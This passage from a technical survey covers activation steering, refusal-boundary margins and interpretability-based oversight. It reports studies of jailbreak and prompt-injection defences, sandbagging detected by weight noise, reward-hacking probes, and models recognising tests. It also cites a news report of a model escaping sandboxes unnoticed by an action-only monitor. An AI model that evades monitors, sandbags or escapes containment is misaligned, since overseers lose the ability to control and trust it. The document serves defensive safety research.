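When a researcher removes one part of a network, later parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this self-repair, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later found it across model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcompensated.

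Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already present before the removal. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons account for just over half of the verdict. Instead of only removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

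$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which opposes the main neurons even in normal operation. Suppose the main neurons contribute 3 to the verdict and a counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. The total is normally $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. Removing the main signal leaves 0.5, so the verdict falls by only 2, although the main neurons contributed 3. The fall is smaller because the counterweight stops opposing the main neurons, which can look as if a separate mechanism had switched on to repair the damage. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of the 81 later components they tested, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had selected the components for their links to words about truth, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

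*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that layers also partly cancel one another in ordinary operation in five of seven model families. In those families, the cosine between what one layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds averages about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers doubled a layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

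The next layer almost completely cancels a small change along some directions but amplifies it by about half along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this cancellation may be why steering often needs large strengths, although they didn't test that explanation. A threshold measured from the model's final output already includes the effect of these corrections.

### What a refusal vector changes

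Adding a refusal vector mainly changes what attention heads copy from earlier tokens. A head's attention scores determine which tokens it reads from, and its values determine what it copies. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models to refuse 100 harmless requests each, then repeated the test with either the scores or the values fixed at what they would be without steering. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

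| Model | Normal steering | Scores held fixed | Values held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 97 | 43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 86 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 98 | 93 | 51 |

Cheng and colleagues also traced the connections through which refusal vectors act. About a tenth of the connections reproduced at least 85% of a vector's effect on the logits. In Gemma and Llama, vectors from three different training methods had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet used largely the same connections. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore cause refusal by much the same mechanism.

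Setting a random 40% of a vector's coordinates to zero preserved most of its effect, which the researchers take as a sign that the refusal signal is redundant. A simpler explanation may be that the remaining push along the original direction, about 60% of what it was, is still enough to cross the boundary. Measuring the full response curve before and after zeroing the coordinates would help distinguish the two explanations. The partly independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are better evidence for redundancy.

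Removing a direction is a poor test of whether it has any influence, because the model may encode the same information elsewhere. *Steering the Language Axis* found that adding a language direction reliably changed the language of a reply, but removing it did not completely erase the model's representation of language.

### Side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour changes others and tabulates these cross-effects. The researchers first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour without degrading the text. They then steer one behaviour at a range of strengths and record how quickly each of the others changes.

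The effects of steering are hard to predict from the name of the steered behaviour. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering that successfully reduced hallucination generally had few side effects, but one version caused large swings in implicit bias and political views in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering aimed at another behaviour can also weaken refusal. A test that uses both harmless and borderline requests, and scores both too much and too little refusal, would detect this.

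### Diagnosing a failed test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions work as well as the chosen one | The push is too large, or the prompts are already close to the boundary | Use smaller pushes, matched by side effect |
| A probe separates the behaviours, but steering fails | The probe cancels noise or reads information that the behaviour doesn't depend on | Steer with the difference in means |
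| The effect disappears on new prompts | The direction fits particular questions or wording | Rebuild it from more varied prompts and hold out whole questions |
| Opposite pushes have the same effect | The push disrupts the model | Lower the strength and check fluency |
| The first token changes, but the final answer doesn't | Later text reverses the change | Sample full replies and read any reasoning |
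| Adding a direction works, but removing it does little | Other components carry the same signal, or counterweights relax | Vary the signal in steps and measure later layers |

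## What boundary measurements offer to oversight

People who oversee AI agents mostly monitor the agents' actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

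*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The article also reports tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in several simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a model can do). In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes it attempted went unnoticed by a monitor that was shown only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Even with its safeguards off, the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

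Overseers want measurements of activations because they don't depend on what a model writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) mentions activations as another route to monitoring and predicts that written reasoning will become less useful as models improve. But UK AISI says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and reached a similar view. Developers are starting to use simple probes in production, but more advanced internal methods are still experimental. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also judges that interpretability is not yet good enough to replace visible reasoning. Boundary measurements are among the less developed interpretability methods.

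### Testing before release

An ordinary safety test counts failures. If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper confidence bound). The count would also be the same for a model whose states are all far from the boundary and one that only just passes.

For each prompt, a margin-based evaluation would report the smallest change to the activations found to flip the model's behaviour, perhaps measured in standard deviations of ordinary activations. Two models might both refuse all 300 harmful prompts, while one has 40 prompts within one standard deviation of the boundary and the other has none. Because a search gives only an upper limit on the margin, the evaluation can show that a refusal is fragile but can't prove that it is robust.

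Boundary measurements are useful for a model that people reach only through prompts if internal fragility predicts failures on prompts. The closest evidence comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). They studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that training had made worse at answering questions about hazardous biology. They attacked each version with five prompt-based methods and six methods that tamper with the model's activations or weights, then measured how much of the lost accuracy came back.

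Models that were more vulnerable to changes in activations also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. Vulnerability to pruning (deleting weights) and to fine-tuning on harmless text also predicted vulnerability to prompts. Adding tampering results to a regression with four predictors raised the correlation between its predictions and the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83, so the tampering results added some information, but not much.

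Fine-tuning on relevant text gave a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then supplied a prompt attack it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and were clearest with pruning and harmless fine-tuning rather than with changes to activations.

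A cautious estimate can also be very loose. The table gives accuracy for four of the eight training methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Training method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
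| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |

With representation rerouting, prompts recovered almost nothing, while tampering recovered nearly everything. The tampering result is the relevant one if the weights are public or might leak. For a model that users can reach only through an interface, it greatly exaggerates the danger from the prompts Che and colleagues tried.

The study also doesn't test margins directly. Che and colleagues measured how well each attack worked, not the smallest change that worked, and each attack had to work across many prompts, whereas a margin is defined for a single state. Most of the 65 versions are successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they are not independent. When the researchers repeated the comparison on nine versions of the same model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no clear correlation between tampering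 and single-turn prompt attacks, which they attribute to the small sample. Tampering did correlate well with a multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs.

A direct test would measure margins on several hundred prompts, have people who don't know the results reword the prompts, and check whether those with small margins fail first. *TamperBench* (2026) is a common framework for tampering tests that measures refusals and general ability together. Margin tests would also need to measure general ability, since a model that has stopped producing sensible text can appear very hard to flip.

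### Training that widens the margin

If small margins are a weakness, a developer can try to enlarge them. Latent adversarial training does this by training the model against the worst push it can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(h + \delta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the loss $L_\theta$ is high when the model misbehaves. At each step, a search looks for the push $\delta$, no longer than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss the most. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that push. If the model resisted every such push, its margin would be at least $\varepsilon$. But the search can miss the worst push, so this method, unlike a smoothing certificate, doesn't guarantee that margin.

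According to Che and colleagues, several groups used latent adversarial training in 2024 to improve defences against kinds of attack that the training had not included. But in their own experiment, adding it to random misdirection left the model about as vulnerable as before. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by 7 points with latent adversarial training and 8 points without it, and the best tampering attack raised accuracy by 32 points with it and 31 without. This is one comparison, on forgetting facts, so it is weak evidence about refusal or honesty.

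A more recent method trains on activations without searching for pushes. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested it on five reasoning models. They credit Irpan and colleagues with introducing it in 2025 for models that don't write out their reasoning. Each training pair consists of a plain prompt and a "wrapped" version, such as the same harmful request in a disguise. The loss is the squared distance between the states they produce:

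$$L = \sum_\ell \sum_t \big\| h_\theta(\text{wrapped})_{\ell,t} - h_0(\text{plain})_{\ell,t} \big\|^2$$

The sums run over every layer $\ell$ and over the tokens $t$ that end both prompts, usually about six formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. The state $h_0$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. Training therefore teaches the model to start its reply to the wrapped prompt from nearly the state the original model would have reached on the plain prompt. A second term keeps the model's states on harmless prompts where they were.

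Consistency training moves the model's internal states, whereas latent adversarial training tries to move the boundary away from them. Suppose a plain request has a refusal score of 4 and a disguised version has a score of −1. Perfect consistency would raise the disguised request's score to 4. If the plain request scored only 0.5, the disguised one would rise only to 0.5, leaving both close to the boundary.

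To defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, the researchers trained each model on about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts. They then trained a separate model to attack each defended one. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against the original models, but almost never against three of the five models given activation consistency training. A fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time against four of those five. General knowledge scores fell by a few points.

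Results were more mixed for prompt injection, where text the model is processing contains instructions from someone other than the user. The researchers compared activation training with output training, which teaches the model to reproduce its own reply to the plain prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time after activation training and 4.4% after output training. Activation training did better against attackers trained on the defended model, who succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after output training. The two comparisons use different benchmarks, which may explain part of the reversal. Neither method protected Gemma 4 against the trained attackers.

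Shah and colleagues also tested whether the defence depends on the model's written reasoning. They gave defended models a disguised request along with reasoning from the original model that already contained a decision to comply. Models with activation training still refused, while models with output training often complied. This suggests that activation training settles the refusal before the reasoning begins.

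In the same study, the researchers steered Qwen3-8B at a range of strengths. The steering vector was the average difference between the trained and original models' states at the shared tokens, scaled to length one at each layer. Adding it made the original model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it weakened the trained model's refusals. Neither model changed much at strength 1. Their jailbreak refusal rates crossed near strength 5, and by 10 each model behaved almost as the other had before steering. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero up to strength 5 and reached about 21% at the highest strength.

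A simple calculation helps interpret the crossing. Suppose training did nothing except move every state a distance $D$ along a direction $d$. Then

$$h_{\text{original}} + \alpha d = h_{\text{trained}} - (D - \alpha)\,d$$

At $\alpha = D/2$, the pushed original model and the pushed trained model are in the same state, so they must refuse equally often. At $\alpha = D$, each is in the state where the other started. Refusal rates that cross near $\alpha = 5$ and swap near $\alpha = 10$ therefore fit a shift of roughly 10 units, though only loosely, because the researchers pushed at several layers and the pushes add up.

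The value of 5 is therefore the strength at which two models refuse equally often, averaged over many prompts, rather than a margin. Their shared refusal rate could be 30% or 70%. The defence worked against the prompts the researchers tried, but that doesn't show that the model resists changes to its activations. Shah and colleagues warn that attackers with access to the model's gradients might still get past the defence.

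### Monitoring near a boundary

A monitor could also respond while a model is running. If a state lies near a boundary, the system might resample the next sentence, send the case to a stronger monitor, or hold an action until a person approves it. But most states are not near a boundary that matters, so even a decent detector raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose 2% of the sentences in a set of reasoning traces are commitment junctures. A detector catches 70% of them and also flags 30% of the other sentences, which is slightly better than Merrill and Srivastava's best classifier. Out of 1,000 sentences, 20 are junctures and the detector flags 14 of those. It also flags 294 of the remaining 980. The share of alerts that are right is

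$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.7}{0.02 \times 0.7 + 0.98 \times 0.3} = \frac{14}{308} \approx 5\%$$

A reviewer would check 22 alerts for each real juncture found. A 50-sentence trace with no juncture would set off about 15 alerts, so nearly every trace would reach the reviewer. The detector could flag only 1.4% of ordinary sentences if half its alerts were to be right and it still caught 70% of junctures.

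Such a detector might still help decide where to use computation. Running 50 continuations from every sentence would take 50,000 continuations per 1,000 sentences. Running them only from flagged sentences would take 15,400 and cover 70% of the junctures. The same number of sentences chosen at random would cover 31%.

Automatic resampling also tolerates false alarms much better than human review does. If the system discards every flagged sentence and draws another from the same distribution until one passes, junctures make up

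$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.3}{0.02 \times 0.3 + 0.98 \times 0.7} \approx 0.9\%$$

of the sentences it keeps. That is less than half the original rate, for about 45% more generated sentences. The remaining junctures are exactly the ones the detector misses, however. And if the model would deceive in 90% of continuations anyway, replacing one sentence may only delay the outcome.

Distance from a boundary is also a poor signal of danger by itself. A borderline request puts a model near its refusal boundary for good reason, while a firmly deceptive model is far from any boundary. Merrill and Srivastava found a deceptive juncture in only 16% to 58% of deceptive traces, depending on the model. If each trace with a juncture has only one, a detector that catches 70% of junctures would catch about 11% to 41% of deceptive traces.

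It makes more sense to monitor which side of the boundary a state is on, and to use its distance from the boundary to decide how much to trust the answer. Ordinary activation probes already monitor the side. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to grade it, and the company built probes that detect this signal in real time. The forum post *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* describes classifiers that assess an agent's tool call from its internal state before the call runs. The post presents them as an extra signal alongside existing monitoring, and doesn't claim that they would have caught a recent deception incident at UK AISI.

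A boundary measurement could add a second stage to these probes. When a probe's score is close to its threshold, the system could resample from that point and measure how often the bad outcome follows. If, hypothetically, the second stage kept 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, the 308 alerts above would fall to about 16, of which 13 would be correct. Outside games with fixed rules, the second stage would also need a judge to label each continuation, and the judge's error rate could easily exceed 1%.

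### Noise tests for withheld ability

A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to UK AISI's update on its sandbagging research, this matters because developers who underestimate a model may not put sufficient safeguards in place.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) proposed adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the withholding before it does much damage to the model's underlying ability. Suppose a model would score 80% if it tried but deliberately scores 30%. If noise stops the withholding on 40% of questions and lowers real ability to 75%, the score rises to $0.4 \times 75 + 0.6 \times 30 = 48\%$. The same noise would lower an honest model's score from 80% to 75%.

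The researchers told models to underperform, then raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They consistently found improvements with only five samples of noise. Depending on the model, between 61% and 100% of individual noise trials produced a larger improvement than any the researchers had seen in the same model without the instruction to underperform.

They also tested models trained to show their full ability only when a prompt contained a password. Noise raised scores only when the password was missing. This is a good control because it compares the same weights with and without sandbagging.

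An evaluator with an unfamiliar model has a harder task. The study found no consistent relationship between noise level and recovery across models and benchmarks, so the evaluator has to try many noise levels. The best of many scores will look high by chance. For a model that gets half of 200 questions right, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the best of 101 independent scores would be about 9 points above the true rate even if noise had no effect. Real scores would vary less because every run uses the same questions, but the bias remains. The researchers could correct for it by comparing with the same model without the instruction to underperform, but an evaluator may have no such version.

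Some rises in score don't indicate hidden ability. On questions with four options, a model that avoids every right answer scores 0%, and noise that made it answer at random would raise its score to 25%. The evaluator should therefore look for scores above chance, and preferably confirm the ability in some other way. If the score doesn't rise, the result is even harder to interpret, because random changes mostly miss the directions that matter. The models in the 2024 study were also acting on an instruction or a simple password, and a model that withheld ability for reasons of its own might respond differently.

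### Who can make the measurements

Margins, probes and noise tests all require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, argues that evaluators should get this access because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them than in ordinary use. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one UK AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

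Even with access to a model's internals, if the model recognises that it is being tested, the measured margin describes its state during the test. Its state in ordinary use could be much closer to the boundary. Evaluators would want to repeat the measurement on activations recorded from real use, which raises questions of privacy as well as access.

A developer could also run an outside evaluator's tests and return only the results, though the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run them properly. Resampling needs less access, since the evaluator only has to restart the model from a partial reply. But it depends on the reasoning text and is less informative when the model decides without writing out its reasoning.

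### Stable deception

A large margin means that a behaviour is hard to change, but it doesn't mean the behaviour is good. A state 10 units inside the deceptive region has the same margin as one 10 units inside the honest region. Consistency training has the same limitation. Activation consistency training uses the original model's state on the plain prompt as its target, so if the original model would have helped with a harmful request, that target leads to compliance.

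In practice, evaluators should measure the behaviour first and the margin second. For honesty, they can use cases where they know the truth, or a benchmark such as MASK. The margin can then help distinguish a reliably honest model from one that would start lying after a small disturbance. It can't reveal a kind of deception that none of the test cases brings out.

### Helping attackers

A list of the prompts, layers and directions where a model is weakest would interest an attacker, but how much it would help depends on the attacker's existing access. Anyone with the weights of an open model can compute such a list themselves. An attacker who has only a chat window can't change activations directly and would still have to find a prompt with the same effect, which may not exist.

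Shah and colleagues faced a version of this question because their evaluation required them to train attacking models. They decided to release these models, arguing that they target particular defended models, don't seem to transfer easily to others, and are weaker than published attacks. That argument is reasonable for research on small open models, but it would be weaker for a detailed map of a leading closed model, since the map might be the hardest part to obtain.

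Evaluators can avoid most of the risk by publishing only the distribution of margins. For example, they could report that four per cent of tested refusals had margins below one standard deviation, which would inform a regulator or a customer without identifying the refusals. The developer needs the details of those refusals to repair the model, and independent evaluators may need them to check the result.

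### Training against the measurement

Once developers train a model to do well on a measurement, the measurement may stop tracking what it was meant to track. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a related warning that written reasoning may be a fragile signal, which development decisions could damage.

Margins are easy to inflate. Suppose a model doubles the length of an activation just before a step that rescales activations to a standard length. The rescaling removes the change, so the behaviour stays the same, but the distance to the boundary in ordinary units has doubled. Dividing the distance by the activation's length would correct for this. Less obvious kinds of inflation can arise in training, as when the final layer compensated for Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty on stretching.

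Training on activations can also make a monitor that reads them less reliable. A probe whose threshold was set on the original model may give wrong answers after consistency training shifts the activations it reads, even if nobody trained against the probe. Developers would have to recalibrate the probe after each round of training and check it on fresh examples.

The usual protection is to keep the training target separate from the test. A developer might train with pushes at some layers and measure margins at others, using a different norm, while an outside group keeps another test secret. The final check should be on behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained on distances between activations but judged the result by whether new attackers succeeded, so a model that had only learned to shrink those distances would have failed.
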